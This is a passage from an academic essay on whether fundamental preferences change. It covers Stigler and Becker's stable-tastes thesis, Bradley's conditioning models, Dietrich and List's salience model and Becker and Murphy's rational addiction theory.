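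The difference is that the first woman can cite her brother's death as a reason for staying at home, given what she wants, whereas the second can cite it only as a cause, much as someone might explain a limp by mentioning a fall. Showing that a person had just learned something is therefore not enough to show that a change is derived. Almost any event that affects people also informs them of something, if only that the event has happened, so an observer looking for new information will usually find some.

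The second version also has a stable-preference explanation. Perhaps the woman only ever wanted company for the enjoyment it gave her, and grief has made parties joyless. In that case her circumstances have changed, since an evening out now gives her less of what she wants. What she says might help distinguish the two explanations. At least part of her earlier preference has probably survived if she misses her old evenings and wishes she could enjoy them again, but probably not if going out now seems pointless to her and she has no wish to feel otherwise. The example therefore establishes that information *can* cause a fundamental change, but leaves open how often grief does so.

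### Which account is simpler

Stigler and Becker also defended stable tastes by arguing that "no other approach of remotely comparable generality and power" was available. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that this is wrong if taken literally, because a model that allows preferences to change usually includes the stable model as a special case with zero change, so it can describe everything the stable model can and more. They suggest a more charitable reading, on which stable tastes can explain all the phenomena with a simpler theory and no ad hoc assumptions, meaning assumptions added only to make the theory fit.

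Assuming that fundamental preferences are fixed does keep the model simple in standard cases, and even critics such as Dietrich and List, in *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), call it "elegant and parsimonious". But holding tastes fixed can complicate the rest of the theory. In the heroin example, both accounts contain one quantity that changes, but the stable-preference account also needs an unobserved commodity, euphoria. Stigler and Becker also acknowledged in a footnote that the assumption of stable preferences, applied consistently, implies that people never value an enjoyment less merely because it comes later. Apparent impatience then needs another explanation.

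In a passage from *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, Bradley wrote that the suppositions needed to keep tastes constant "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" they replace, and no better constrained by evidence. He meant suppositions about changes in belief, but the worry applies equally to unmeasured stocks of capital.

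Dietrich and List raised a related difficulty in a 2013 paper that Strohmaier and Messerli also discuss. A theorist can try to explain away any apparent change of preference by describing the alternatives in finer detail until one fixed ranking covers them all. The person then counts as having learned which of the finer alternatives is on offer. This strategy must respect the formal limits on learning, and it also multiplies the things a person must have preferences about. Suppose someone ranks five ways of spending an evening, which involves 10 pairwise comparisons. If the theorist splits each of the five according to whether four yes-or-no conditions hold (she is tired, she is grieving, and so on), there are 80 alternatives and 3,160 comparisons. Dietrich and List objected that such a theory avoids changes in preference only by attributing implausibly complicated minds to people.

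The difficulty is somewhat smaller than it sounds, because nobody has to store 3,160 separate comparisons. A short rule, such as "quiet evenings when tired, otherwise company", would generate many of them. But a theorist who appeals to such a rule should have some reason to think the person had it all along. If the only evidence for a part about grief is that she stopped going out when she was grieving, the theorist has fitted the rule to the behavior it is supposed to explain.

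Stigler and Becker could fairly reply that we should judge simplicity over the whole range of behavior, not case by case. They used the same few ideas (commodities, shadow prices and capital) to explain music, heroin, habit and fashion, whereas someone who posits a new taste for each puzzle needs a separate explanation for each. An added assumption is also less objectionable when it leads to a prediction that could fail. Strohmaier and Messerli conclude that simplicity favors different models in different cases, so it can't support a general policy of explaining away apparent changes in preference.

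They also warn people on their own side that it is "all too easy to postulate preference change to explain whatever puzzle is at hand". Jackets with shoulder pads look much the same now as they did in the 1980s, and someone who believes that tastes change all the time might say that people simply stopped liking the look. That person might never consider that the wearers wanted social distinction all along and that shoulder pads stopped providing it. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that Stigler and Becker could justifiably have said in 1977 that no model with changing preferences was as rigorous as theirs. They think the gap has since narrowed but not closed.

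Requiring a known cause gives this warning some force. It also partly answers Becker and Michael's complaint that changing preferences could explain anything. Someone who posits a change only where an independently known process could produce it has much less freedom. She can't, for example, use heroin's effects on the brain to explain a fall in sales of washing powder.

### Economists who make no claims about minds

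The argument so far assumes that preferences are states of mind. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended a strict behaviorism that rejects this assumption for the purposes of economics. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer also hold that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, and that a theory should represent those choices, ideally as the maximization of some quantity.

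Gul and Pesendorfer accepted some uses of psychology in economics. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they say that economists commonly draw on psychological insights and take account of experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behavior. They contrast this with neuroeconomics, the study of economic decisions with the help of brain research, which "appeals directly to the neuroscience evidence". The causal-pathway argument also relies directly on such evidence, because it uses a fact about the brain to choose between two models that fit the same purchases. If a model's content consists only of its implications for choice, the two models do not differ, and the fact about the brain is irrelevant.

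However, this defense weakens Stigler and Becker's position as much as their critics'. If a user's choices fit both accounts, "her tastes stayed the same and her tolerance grew" is no truer than "she came to want heroin more". An economist may prefer the first because it is convenient, but can't then claim that tastes really are as stable as the Rocky Mountains. Stigler and Becker called their thesis "an assertion about the world". A strict behaviorist defends the practice of modeling people with fixed tastes by giving up that assertion.

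Critics have also questioned whether economics is as separate from the study of the mind as Gul and Pesendorfer suppose. An economist writing for Econlib (2006) agreed that findings in one field can't contradict a field about something else, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But they compared Gul and Pesendorfer to economists who try to secure this separation by definition. Whether economic theories are about minds depends on what the theories contain, and most contain beliefs and desires. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, another reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, concludes that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general procedure for eliciting choices can reveal.

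Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer in rejecting the idea that economists should explain behavior by brain processes instead of by beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List treat "mind" as a psychological notion and "brain" as a physiological one, and hold that a person can be a mentalist without thinking that the mind reduces to the brain. Such a mentalist can accept that preferences exist in the nervous system. But if someone reports that a drug has altered the brain, she will still want to know whether the alteration amounts to a change in what the person wants.

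The importance of the behaviorist objection therefore depends on the economist's purpose. An economist who only wants to forecast heroin sales doesn't need to say whether tastes changed if the two models give the same forecasts. An economist giving advice will find the question harder to avoid. The value of treating the heroin user, for instance, depended on which account of her was true. Hargreaves Heap (2024) argues in *What to Do about Preference Change?* that changing preferences create significant challenges for prescription as well as explanation, and that economists have largely ignored them.

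### Whether the drug reaches what a person values

An economist could accept everything Strohmaier and Messerli assume about minds and brains and still reject their conclusion. Tolerance to heroin is a change in the nervous system, but Stigler and Becker model it as a loss of consumption capital that leaves the user's fundamental preferences unchanged. Both sides can therefore agree that heroin changes the brain. To support a fundamental change in preferences, that effect must alter valuation, meaning how much the person wants an outcome when what it is like stays the same.

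Many changes in the nervous system leave fundamental preferences as they were. A man who loses his hearing stops buying concert tickets, but he may long to hear music as much as he ever did. Each of Strohmaier and Messerli's other examples is open to the same doubt. Nausea in pregnancy can put a woman off coffee by making it unpleasant to drink. After a night without sleep, a report that would have taken an hour takes three, and someone who puts it off may care about it just as much. Brain damage can destroy the skill that gave a hobby its point. All these are changes in circumstances, since they alter what an option leads to or requires.

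To distinguish greater tolerance from a change in preference, a researcher would want to know how much the user would give up for the same felt effect, before and after. In the earlier heroin example, her utility was the money left for other things minus K ÷ euphoria. If K is 100, going from one unit of euphoria to two is worth $50 to her, because K ÷ euphoria falls from 100 to 50. If only her tolerance has changed, and the same euphoria now takes twice as much heroin, that step is still worth $50. If the drug has doubled K, the step is worth $100. The researcher can't learn what the step is worth to her from her purchases alone, which is one reason medical findings on addiction matter to the dispute.

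The best reply to the objection is that the supposedly constant taste is in the nervous system too. If a user has a fundamental preference for euphoria, some state of her brain realizes it, and heroin acts on that brain. The view that the drug reduces her capacity for euphoria without changing her desire for it is a specific claim about what the drug does. The claim might be true, but it needs evidence, and a model that merely assumes it supplies none. Strohmaier and Messerli make this point when they say that a stable-preference model of such cases should come with an argument that the expected effects on preference do not occur.

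An economist cannot rescue the thesis that tastes are stable by counting every effect on the brain as a change in capital, because then no discovery about the brain could count as a change in taste, and the thesis would be true by definition. An article in Mises Daily, an online publication of the Mises Institute, accuses Stigler and Becker of doing roughly this, and so of defining changes in taste "out of existence". Like the relabelling objection in general, the complaint is weaker where the stocks and costs can be measured. It is fair against anyone who uses "capital" even for a change in how much the user will give up for the same euphoria.

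Maturation is probably the hardest of the examples to explain as a change in capital. Most teenagers develop romantic interests that they did not have as small children, and there seems to be no reason, apart from the theory, to believe that they already wanted romance as small children and lacked the capital to produce it. With heroin, the two explanations are closer in plausibility, because tolerance is well known and accounts for at least some of what users do. Drugs affect the brain, which makes a fundamental change likely enough to take seriously, but more detailed evidence is needed to show that such a change drives the growth in use.

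### Whether any preference is fundamental

A more radical objection is that there are no fundamental preferences, so none can change. It comes from a disagreement between Bradley and the game theorist Ken Binmore, which Strohmaier and Messerli examine.

Binmore called a preference intrinsic if nothing a person could learn would change it. He also required preferences, beliefs and judgments about what is feasible to be independent of one another. He named this requirement after Aesop, whose fox decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them. Bradley doubted that anyone has intrinsic preferences in this sense. He pointed out that people want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if it makes others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

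Strohmaier and Messerli agree that few preferences would survive every possible discovery, but their argument doesn't need any that would. News could destroy the taste for company of the woman who received the letter, so that taste was not intrinsic in Binmore's sense, but it was still fundamental in theirs because it did not rest on any other preference. Similarly, someone who would refuse chocolate ice cream if she thought it was poisoned has a preference for chocolate that holds in normal conditions, but it does not follow that she likes chocolate because she wants to avoid poison.

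Bradley's remarks would threaten them only if he meant that every preference a person has rests on further preferences and beliefs. They object that the person would then need either infinitely many preferences or some that rest on each other in a circle. Suppose a person has 1,000 preferences and each rests on at least one other. If you start with any of them and keep moving to one that it rests on, you must return to a preference you have already visited within 1,000 steps, because there are no new ones left.

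If preferences are mental states, it seems a person can't have infinitely many, since a brain can store only so much. Strohmaier and Messerli mention, but don't pursue, the possible answer that the brain stores a procedure for producing preferences as needed. Such a procedure might well produce infinitely many preferences. For example, "more money is better than less" yields a preference between any two sums. But this example doesn't eliminate fundamental preferences, because the preferences about particular sums all rest on the general one, and nothing yet shows that the general one rests on anything. An objector would need a procedure that produced a deeper reason every time someone asked for one, and it is hard to believe that people have such a procedure.

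Circles are a more serious possibility. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, someone prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because she prefers thought to money, and when asked why she prefers thought to money, she replies that she prefers a career in philosophy. This sounds like a failure to answer. It also conflicts with the idea that what a preference rests on is more basic than the preference itself, since two things can't each be more basic than the other. But some philosophers allow circles in the relation of being more basic, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman took a more favorable view of circular justification. A defender of circles could say that a person's preferences support one another, with none more basic than the rest. That is a reasonable picture of how someone's career, friendships and politics fit together. It is less convincing for simple likings, such as preferring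 the smell of old books to perfume, where people readily say they just like one more and do not seem to be leaving anything out.

If the objector is right, most of the case for real change can still be made in other terms. Bradley himself describes desire-driven attitude change, which applies to a whole network of beliefs and desires, whether or not any of them is fundamental. Information can change a belief, and the change then spreads to the desires connected with it. Something can also change a desire directly, as heroin or the letter might, and the effects spread from there. Strohmaier and Messerli note that some of their later models would be difficult to restate in these terms, but the dispute with Stigler and Becker would not be. A theory that allows only beliefs and circumstances to change has no place for a desire that changes directly, even if that desire is not fundamental.

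## Whether learning explains every change, and what else might stay fixed

The narrower alternative to Stigler and Becker's thesis allows only information to change, not circumstances. There is an exact theory of how a rational person learns, so we can work out what this alternative allows and compare it with how people's preferences seem to change.

### Three models of changing preferences

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley distinguished three models by what each lets change. In classical conditioning, new information explains every change in preference, and the person's prior beliefs and fundamental desires stay fixed. Jeffrey conditioning lets her prior beliefs change too. Generalized conditioning also lets her fundamental desires change, so it is the only one of the three that allows fundamental preference change.

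*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) illustrates the first model with a dinner guest who would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. She phones and learns that they are serving fish. She should now prefer to bring white, because she already preferred it on the supposition of fish. This extends Bayesian updating from beliefs to desires.

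Suppose the line is so poor that she comes away only 80% confident of fish. She has learned nothing for certain, so the classical rule doesn't apply, but Jeffrey's does. It starts from a list of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and takes as given how probable each now seems:

new P(B) = Σ old P(B given Aᵢ) × new P(Aᵢ)

Σ means we add the terms for all the possibilities. If she thinks another guest will bring white wine with probability 0.7 given fish and 0.2 given meat, her new probability that the guest will bring it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

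Both rules are correct only if the experience doesn't change her attitudes *given* fish and *given* meat. Bradley notes that this can fail when the way someone learns a thing has its own effects. A person may discover the consequences of heavy drinking by drinking heavily, or discover a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. The two models therefore describe only the rational effects of learning. They don't cover the letter that reports a death and ends someone's taste for company, even though the letter brings information.

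In the form that Strohmaier and Messerli give, Bradley's formula for the third model is

new V(X) = Σ [old V(X given Aᵢ) + new V(Aᵢ)] × new P(Aᵢ given X)

where V is desirability, on a scale that gives zero to anything already certain. To find how much the person now wants X, go through the ways X could turn out. For each one, take how much she used to want X on the supposition that Aᵢ is true, and add how much she now wants Aᵢ itself. Then weight the result by how probable she now thinks Aᵢ would be if X were true. Only her wants on the supposition of each Aᵢ carry over from before. The probabilities and the desirabilities of the Aᵢ can all be new.

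Imagine a woman choosing between a harbor restaurant, where she would end up eating fish nine times in ten, and a grill, where she would eat meat nine times in ten. She cares about what she eats and not at all about where, so the first term in the brackets is zero. If meat is worth 4 to her and fish −4, the harbor restaurant is worth

0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 4 = −3.2

and the grill is worth 3.2. Now let her tastes reverse, so that fish is worth 4 and meat −4. The harbor restaurant rises to 3.2 and the grill falls to −3.2, although all her beliefs are the same. If she had instead learned that the two restaurants had swapped menus, the harbor restaurant would also have risen to 3.2. The third model can represent either story. The narrower thesis is that we never need a story of the first kind.

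### What a learner can expect of her own future wants

There is a limit on how learning can change what someone wants, and it follows from a step in Bradley's mathematics. Let B be an option, such as a career in medicine, and suppose some news is on its way, which will be one of A₁, A₂ and so on. If taking up the career has no bearing on which of these is true, then

V(B) = Σ V(B given Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ)

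Once she learns that A₁ is true, classical conditioning makes V(B given A₁) her new valuation of the career. The right-hand side is therefore the average of all the valuations she might end up with, weighted by the chance she gives to each. In other words,

expected future V(B) = present V(B)

The same is true under Jeffrey conditioning if she expects her future probabilities to average to her present ones. If taking up the career would produce the news, the average must use the probabilities on the supposition that she does so. This applies to someone who expects to learn by trying the work whether it suits tastes she already has.

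Someone who values a career at 10 may thus think she is equally likely to value it later at 15 or at 5. But she can't be certain that learning alone will raise her valuation to 15. If she already knew that what she will learn justifies a valuation of 15, she should value the career at 15 now.

The result limits only the average change, so a large rise can still be likely. Suppose there is one chance in nine that the news will be dreadful and lower her valuation of the career to −30. Her valuation can then rise to 15 in the other eight cases, because 8/9 × 15 − 1/9 × 30 is 10. A reversal of preference can even be almost certain. A person should choose the lottery ticket, with an expected utility of 1, over a cup of coffee worth 0.5, even if she is 99.999% sure that after the draw she will wish she had the coffee. So the fact that a person knew she would probably change her mind isn't enough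 to show that the change is more than learning. To show that, one has to look at how far her valuation should move on average.

The result also allows predictable change through circumstances. A music lover may value an hour of listening today at 10 and know that, after a year's practice, an hour will be worth 15 to her. Listening now and listening after practice are different options, and she can already value the second at 15. Stigler and Becker's account of music depends on people being able to foresee such gains, so the limit on learning does not apply to it.

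It also doesn't rule out a drift that a better-informed observer foresees. The average uses the person's own probabilities, and other people may have better ones. A careers adviser might know that nine in ten people who enter the profession come to value it at 15, and the rest at 5. The adviser then expects the student's valuation to rise to 14, while the student reasonably expects it to stay at 10. If a whole group warms to something, a researcher can't conclude that their tastes changed, because they may all have started with the same mistaken belief.

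We can test whether only ignorance keeps the student's valuation at 10 by telling her what the adviser knows. If so, her valuation should rise to 14 at once. If she believes the adviser and expects to value the career at 14 on average, but still values it at 10 now, then she expects some change besides learning. That change could be a skill she will acquire on the job or a change in what she cares about.

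### Four difficulties for the informational account

In *Where do preferences come from* (2010, in print 2013), Dietrich and List gave three formal objections to explaining away changes of taste by describing the alternatives in finer detail. They also complained about the drawbacks of this approach.

One objection is that Bayesian learning requires people to have already thought of every relevant outcome. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and a person assigns no probability to something she has never thought of. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in a paper also titled *Preference Change*, describe a woman who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. She then has a delicious soup, asks what is in it and immediately takes to turmeric. From then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish comes with turmeric.

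A defender might reply that she always gave a small probability, say 2%, to some unknown ingredient making soup better than fish. That may explain why she was willing to try new soups, but not how she should value turmeric in soup, turmeric on fish and the other combinations she can now consider for the first time. Bradley's later work, as Strohmaier and Messerli report it, adds a separate rule that a person who becomes aware of new alternatives should keep her old attitudes as attitudes conditional on the old range of alternatives. The woman in the example does roughly this, since she still ranks fish above soup when no turmeric is available.

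So the objection succeeds against the claim that every change is Bayesian learning, but it is weaker against the broader claim that tastes are stable. If she likes turmeric because she always liked warm, earthy flavors, her liking is a derived preference, and she just knows another way to satisfy an old one. If her liking doesn't derive from another preference, she has gained a fundamental preference, though she hasn't lost or reversed any she already had.

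Dietrich and List's next objection concerns a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that he would want to drink once inside. Suppose that, at the door, he values an evening of soda with his friends at 10, an evening at home at 6 and an evening of drinking at 2. If his preferences will stay the same and he has nothing left to find out, he should go in and order soda. He goes home because he expects to prefer drinking to soda once he is inside, so going in would lead to the outcome he now values at 2. Learning can't explain this, because someone who expected only to gain information in the bar could choose at least as well with it as without it, and so would have no reason to stay out.

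This is a good argument against the purely informational thesis, but other explanations with fixed preferences remain. Refusing wine for three hours may be such a strain that soda in a bar is worth only 4 to him. Home is then better, and his circumstances change inside the bar while his preferences stay the same. Or he may fear a lapse, in which he would drink while still preferring not to. A promise from the barman not to serve him wine wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because going in would then be safe on any of them, unless the mere sight and smell of wine were a strain. His staying away shows that he doesn't trust the situation, but we would need to know more about what goes on in him at the bar to say that his preferences reverse there.

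The remaining formal objection is that learning can't be undone. Each piece of certain information eliminates some possibilities, and no later information brings them back. Dietrich and List infer that the informational account would make many preference changes irreversible and could not explain a person who repeatedly switches back and forth, unless it used an enormous number of alternatives.

As it stands, this is the weakest of the three, because a preference can switch back while the possibilities keep shrinking. Suppose someone can have 5 for certain or a gamble that pays 12, 10, 1 or 1, each with equal chance. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so she prefers it. When she learns that it won't pay 12, its average falls to 4 and she prefers the sure 5. When she then learns that one of the two outcomes of 1 is also ruled out, the average rises to 5.5 and she prefers the gamble again. Since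 every piece of news removes at least one possibility, 100 such reversals need at least 101 possibilities, which is not many. The number becomes enormous only if we allow for every pattern of switching, since a person who might go either way on each of 100 days has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

Jeffrey conditioning weakens the objection further. The guest on the poor telephone line raised her probability of fish to 0.8, but a text message could return it to its original value, and she would then lose her preference for white wine. Bradley proves that generalized conditioning is reversible as long as no possibility's probability falls to zero. The objection therefore applies only to information that people treat as certain, which they seldom have reason to do. Many everyday reversals also involve different options with the same name. For example, someone who wants a walk on Monday, a film on wet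 Tuesday and a walk again on Wednesday has learned about the weather on three different days.

A better version of the objection starts from the result about expected valuations. Suppose a woman is thinking about retiring to the coast at 65. She knows that she values the idea at 15 or more every August and at 5 or less every February, and that the value never falls below 0. Suppose also that she could buy and sell the prospect at whatever value she currently puts on it. If she were only learning, she would expect no change in the value on average, so she could not expect to profit from any scheme of buying and selling. But she could buy whenever the value was 5 or less and sell whenever it was 15 or more. Each climb would earn her at least 10, and the most she could lose is 5, on a last purchase that she never resold. For the average profit to be zero, the expected number of climbs can't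 be more than a half. A rational learner could not expect even one such climb over the rest of her life, but this woman expects one every year.

The season in which she thinks about retirement has no effect on what retirement would be like, so the difference in her circumstances between August and February doesn't explain the swings in her preference. Her beliefs might swing irrationally if she forgets each summer how bleak the winters are. Otherwise, the change is in how much she cares about the sea compared with, for example, being near her friends. Either way, the swings are hard to explain as learning because she can predict them, however many or few there are.

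The objection that the set of alternatives becomes implausibly large is stronger if preferences range over whole sequences of events, as they must when a theorist wants one ranking to cover choices made at different times. With the earlier example's 80 alternatives for one evening, there are 80⁷ possible weeks, or about 21 trillion. If the value of a week is the sum of the values of its evenings, 80 numbers are still enough to rank every week. The objection is strongest when no simplifying rule like this is available, because what a person wants on Thursday depends on what happened on Monday.

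### Salience changes while a ranking stays fixed

In Dietrich and List's own proposal, something also stays constant while a person's preferences among the options change. They suggest that people form preferences in response to only some of an option's properties. The properties that currently influence a person's preferences are *motivationally salient*. For example, someone buying a car may care whether it is cheap, safe and clean, but not whether it will impress the neighbors. Another buyer may care about little except impressing them. After an attack of gallstones, someone who used to choose food for its richness may choose it for its effect on health.

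The person also has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which Dietrich and List call a weighing relation. In their model, she prefers x to y if x's combination of salient properties ranks higher than y's, and properties that aren't salient don't affect the comparison.

Their example uses four cakes, each of which is either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The fixed ranking is

sweet and healthy > healthy > sweet > neither

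and it produces a different order of the cakes for each set of salient properties.

| Salient properties | Resulting order of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy > unsweetened healthy > sweet unhealthy > unsweetened unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Both sweet cakes tied > both unsweetened cakes tied |
| Health only | Both healthy cakes tied > both unhealthy cakes tied |
| Neither | All four tied |

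She is choosing between the sweet, unhealthy cake and the unsweetened, healthy one. If only sweetness is salient to her, the first cake's list of salient properties contains "sweet" and the second's is empty, so she prefers the first. When health also becomes salient, she compares "sweet" with "healthy" and prefers the second. Her preference can change this way even if she knew from the start which cake was bad for her.

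A change in salience differs from learning because properties can lose salience as well as gain it, whereas a Bayesian who has learned something for certain never unlearns it. In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about the features of things that matter to the poor. The second person has forgotten nothing about poverty. Salience can also change predictably. The man at the door of the bar can foresee that the pleasures of wine will become salient inside, and the woman with plans for her retirement can foresee how the sea will matter to her next August.

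Dietrich and List derive the fixed ranking from two conditions rather than assuming it. First, a person must be indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, when another property becomes salient, her preference between two options that both lack it must stay the same. Making health salient, for example, can't change how she ranks two unhealthy cakes. If she meets both conditions in every possible motivational state, and the properties that any two of those states share can also be salient on their own, then a single ranking of combinations of properties accounts for all her preferences.

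The proposal has a problem like the one Dietrich and List raise against their opponents. With 20 properties, there are 2²⁰ combinations to rank, more than a million. They reply in part that the person need not be able to consult the ranking. *A model of non-informational preference change* also shows that, under somewhat different conditions, an option's value is just a sum with one term for each salient dimension, so 20 dimensions need only 20 scales. The same kind of simplification made the 21 trillion weeks manageable. It seems fair to allow it to both sides or to neither, and on that basis the number of alternatives does not favor either side.

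Strohmaier and Messerli object that the fixed ranking is too rigid. In the cake example, the ranking puts "sweet" above "neither" and "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", so whatever is salient, the person can never strictly prefer an unsweetened cake to a sweet one that is equally healthy. Yet people do come to find sweet things cloying. To describe this, we would have to change the ranking, or add a property such as "cloying" and claim that it was in the person's ranking all along. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that forbids changing the ranking, and think it would be bold to posit a psychological law against it. Changes in salience are probably one of several kinds of preference change.

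### Options as the person perceives them

Dietrich and List also offer a second reading of the same mathematics, which they call a "double ontology". It distinguishes the options as the theorist describes them from the options as the person perceives them. Each context works like a lens that turns the first into the second. Her preferences among perceived options are fundamental and never change, while her preferences among the theorist's options are derived and depend on the context:

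she prefers x to y in a context ⇔ she prefers x as perceived there to y as perceived there

Someone who perceives a café latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may come to prefer one without any change in her underlying preferences. In the cake example, a person for whom only sweetness is salient perceives two options, sweet and unsweetened, where the theorist sees four.

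The second reading fits the coffee better than the cakes. A novice may be unable to taste the difference between the two coffees. The person at the cake counter could say which cakes were unhealthy if asked, so in the ordinary sense she perceives four different cakes, but she doesn't care about the difference in health. Dietrich and List treat the choice between the readings as largely a matter of taste, and suggest that psychology may eventually have to settle it.

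The second reading seems at first to prove Stigler and Becker right. The lens turns ordinary options into perceived ones, much as households in their theory turn goods into commodities, and both theories treat preferences over the results as fixed. The resemblance is closest in their account of advertising, where a ring yields as much prestige as its buyer believes it does.

But a change in the lens can do things that neither information nor a change in circumstances can. Dietrich and List apply their model to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a player's fixed ranking orders combinations of salient payoffs by their total. If only her own payoff is salient, she defects, because 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0.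 If the other player's payoff becomes salient too, she adds the two and cooperates, because 4 beats 3 and 3 beats 2.

The ranking stayed the same, yet a selfish person became considerate. She always knew what the other player stood to gain, and the payoffs didn't change. If her tastes still count as stable, then the claim that tastes are stable rules out little that anyone would have called a change of taste. Stigler and Becker were trying to avoid this sort of explanation, which relies on a change in whose welfare counts for someone.

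Stigler and Becker's consumers also plan differently from the drinker. They weigh today's enjoyment against its later effects using one set of preferences, which they expect to keep. The drinker has no single ranking of soda, home and wine that governs his choices both at the door and inside. His preferences among perceived options may be constant, but that doesn't mean he can rely on himself to carry out a plan.

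Whether his change of preference is fundamental depends on whether the fixed ranking is itself a preference. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that it is, and point out that Dietrich and List later came to describe it as one. On that view, his wanting the sweet cake depends on a deeper preference and on what is salient, so a change in salience can change what he wants without changing his fundamental preferences. This would explain how fundamental preferences stay fixed without requiring new information or new circumstances, unlike Stigler and Becker's explanation.

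Dietrich and List also allow a thinner interpretation, on which the ranking only summarizes how a person is disposed to form preferences in different states. Her preferences could not then rest on the ranking, because it would not be anything in her mind. The selfish player was always disposed to cooperate if the other's payoff came to matter to her, but it would be odd to conclude that she had always cared about it. Anything whose preferences change in a regular way has fixed dispositions in this sense. A man who turns cruel after a head injury was always disposed to turn cruel after that injury, but this would not show that his values had stayed the same. So on the thin interpretation, a change in salience can be a fundamental preference change. The thicker interpretation needs evidence that the ranking is a real state of mind, for instance that the selfish player already judged an outcome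 better when it was better for both.

### What makes a property count

In its bare form, a theory that can choose both the salient properties and the ranking can fit anything, because a theorist can invent a separate property for every cake in every situation and then declare the right ones salient. Dietrich and List answer that the model makes definite predictions once someone adds hypotheses about three things: which sets of properties can be salient together, which observable situations make which properties salient, and how the person ranks the combinations.

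Even one of these constraints rules out some patterns of preference. If no more than three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most 2³, or eight, levels of preference, so someone who consistently ranked nine cakes with no ties would refute the hypothesis. If every situation makes the same properties salient, a person's preferences cannot vary with the situation, and the model reduces to the standard one. Dietrich and List also mention the suggestion, from Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and unpaid blood donation, that attention to money can make people overlook an act's charitable side. If the two can never be salient together, a donor who is thinking about the fee should be indifferent between two clinics that pay the same, even if one helps far more people.

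These tests require a way to identify the salient properties without relying on the preferences they are meant to explain. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the theory gives no informative account of this. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A theorist could say that only the cup's color counts and still predict your choice correctly.

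Swapping the cups would expose that mistake, since you would follow the coffee. But a swap isn't always possible, and Schwarz has a further worry. We could count only the properties that are the person's reasons for her preference. This gives the right answer about the cups, but then we can't use salience to explain what her reasons are. It also becomes unclear what role attention plays, although the theory was attractive because of the idea that people attend to different things in different situations. Saying that wine's pleasures become salient in the bar would just mean that they become the man's reasons for wanting wine, which is close to what we hoped to explain.

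Schwarz adds that many of the reasons people give don't belong in the model. Someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining wants to stay dry, and rain is a reason only because she believes an umbrella will keep her dry. If she stops carrying it when the sky clears, new information has changed a derived preference. A change in salience would be a change in how much being dry matters to her. To use the model, an observer would first have to separate these two kinds of reason, and so would already need to know a good deal about what she believes.

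Dietrich and List deliberately left salience undefined. They leave it to psychology to determine which properties are salient, and say that salience might turn out to involve attention, emotional response, vivid understanding or plain awareness. *A model of non-informational preference change* describes two ways to read their conditions. They are claims about people that could prove false if salience has psychological content of its own, and otherwise they are only rules for applying the word. Under the second reading, if a person prefers one of two options that share all their supposedly salient properties, the theorist can conclude only that the list of salient properties was wrong, not that the theory is.

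The explanation of the drinker's behavior therefore needs an independent measure, as Stigler and Becker's explanation of heroin use did. The measure would have to show what someone is attending to or moved by, separately from what he chooses. Suppose a researcher found that the man attended to the taste of wine, and to the harm it would do him, just as much inside the bar as he had at the door. If he now wanted to drink anyway, a change in attention could not explain it, and we would have reason to doubt the model's assumption that his ranking stays fixed.

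## What the evidence on addiction shows

Stigler and Becker relied on the example of heroin, as did their critics Strohmaier and Messerli. Addiction is a good test of their views because the evidence goes well beyond purchases, which each side can explain. Economists have studied how smokers respond to news about future prices, and doctors have seen drugs and brain injuries start or stop addictive behavior.

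### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, extended Stigler and Becker's account to a person who plans over a whole lifetime. In their model, utility at any moment is

utility = u(y, c, S)

where c is current use of the addictive good, y is everything else the person consumes, and S is the stock of consumption capital left by past use. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ. The function u never changes, and the person foresees how using the good will affect her later enjoyment, health and earnings.

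Past use of a harmful good lowers the utility a person gets from a given amount, which is tolerance, and raises the value of one more unit, which is reinforcement. A heavy smoker can experience both. She may feel worse than she did before she ever smoked and still gain more from the next cigarette than a nonsmoker would.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later. Reinforcement alone doesn't guarantee this, because someone who sees the harm mounting has a growing reason to cut back. Their condition is

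(σ + 2δ) × R > H

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, R is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of another dose, and H is how fast the harm from an extra unit grows as the stock gets larger. Suppose R is 4, H is 5 and δ is 0.5. If someone discounts the future at 5% a year, the left side is 4.2 and the condition fails. At 50%, the left side is 6 and the condition holds. So two people whose bodies respond identically to a drug can differ in whether they are prone to addiction, just because one is less patient.

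When reinforcement is strong enough, moderate use becomes unstable. Above some threshold, use keeps growing, and below it, use falls to zero. Becker and Murphy used this instability to explain why people with strong addictions quit abruptly and why people seldom remain light smokers for long. A divorce or a war can also push someone over the threshold, and she may stay addicted after the stress ends.

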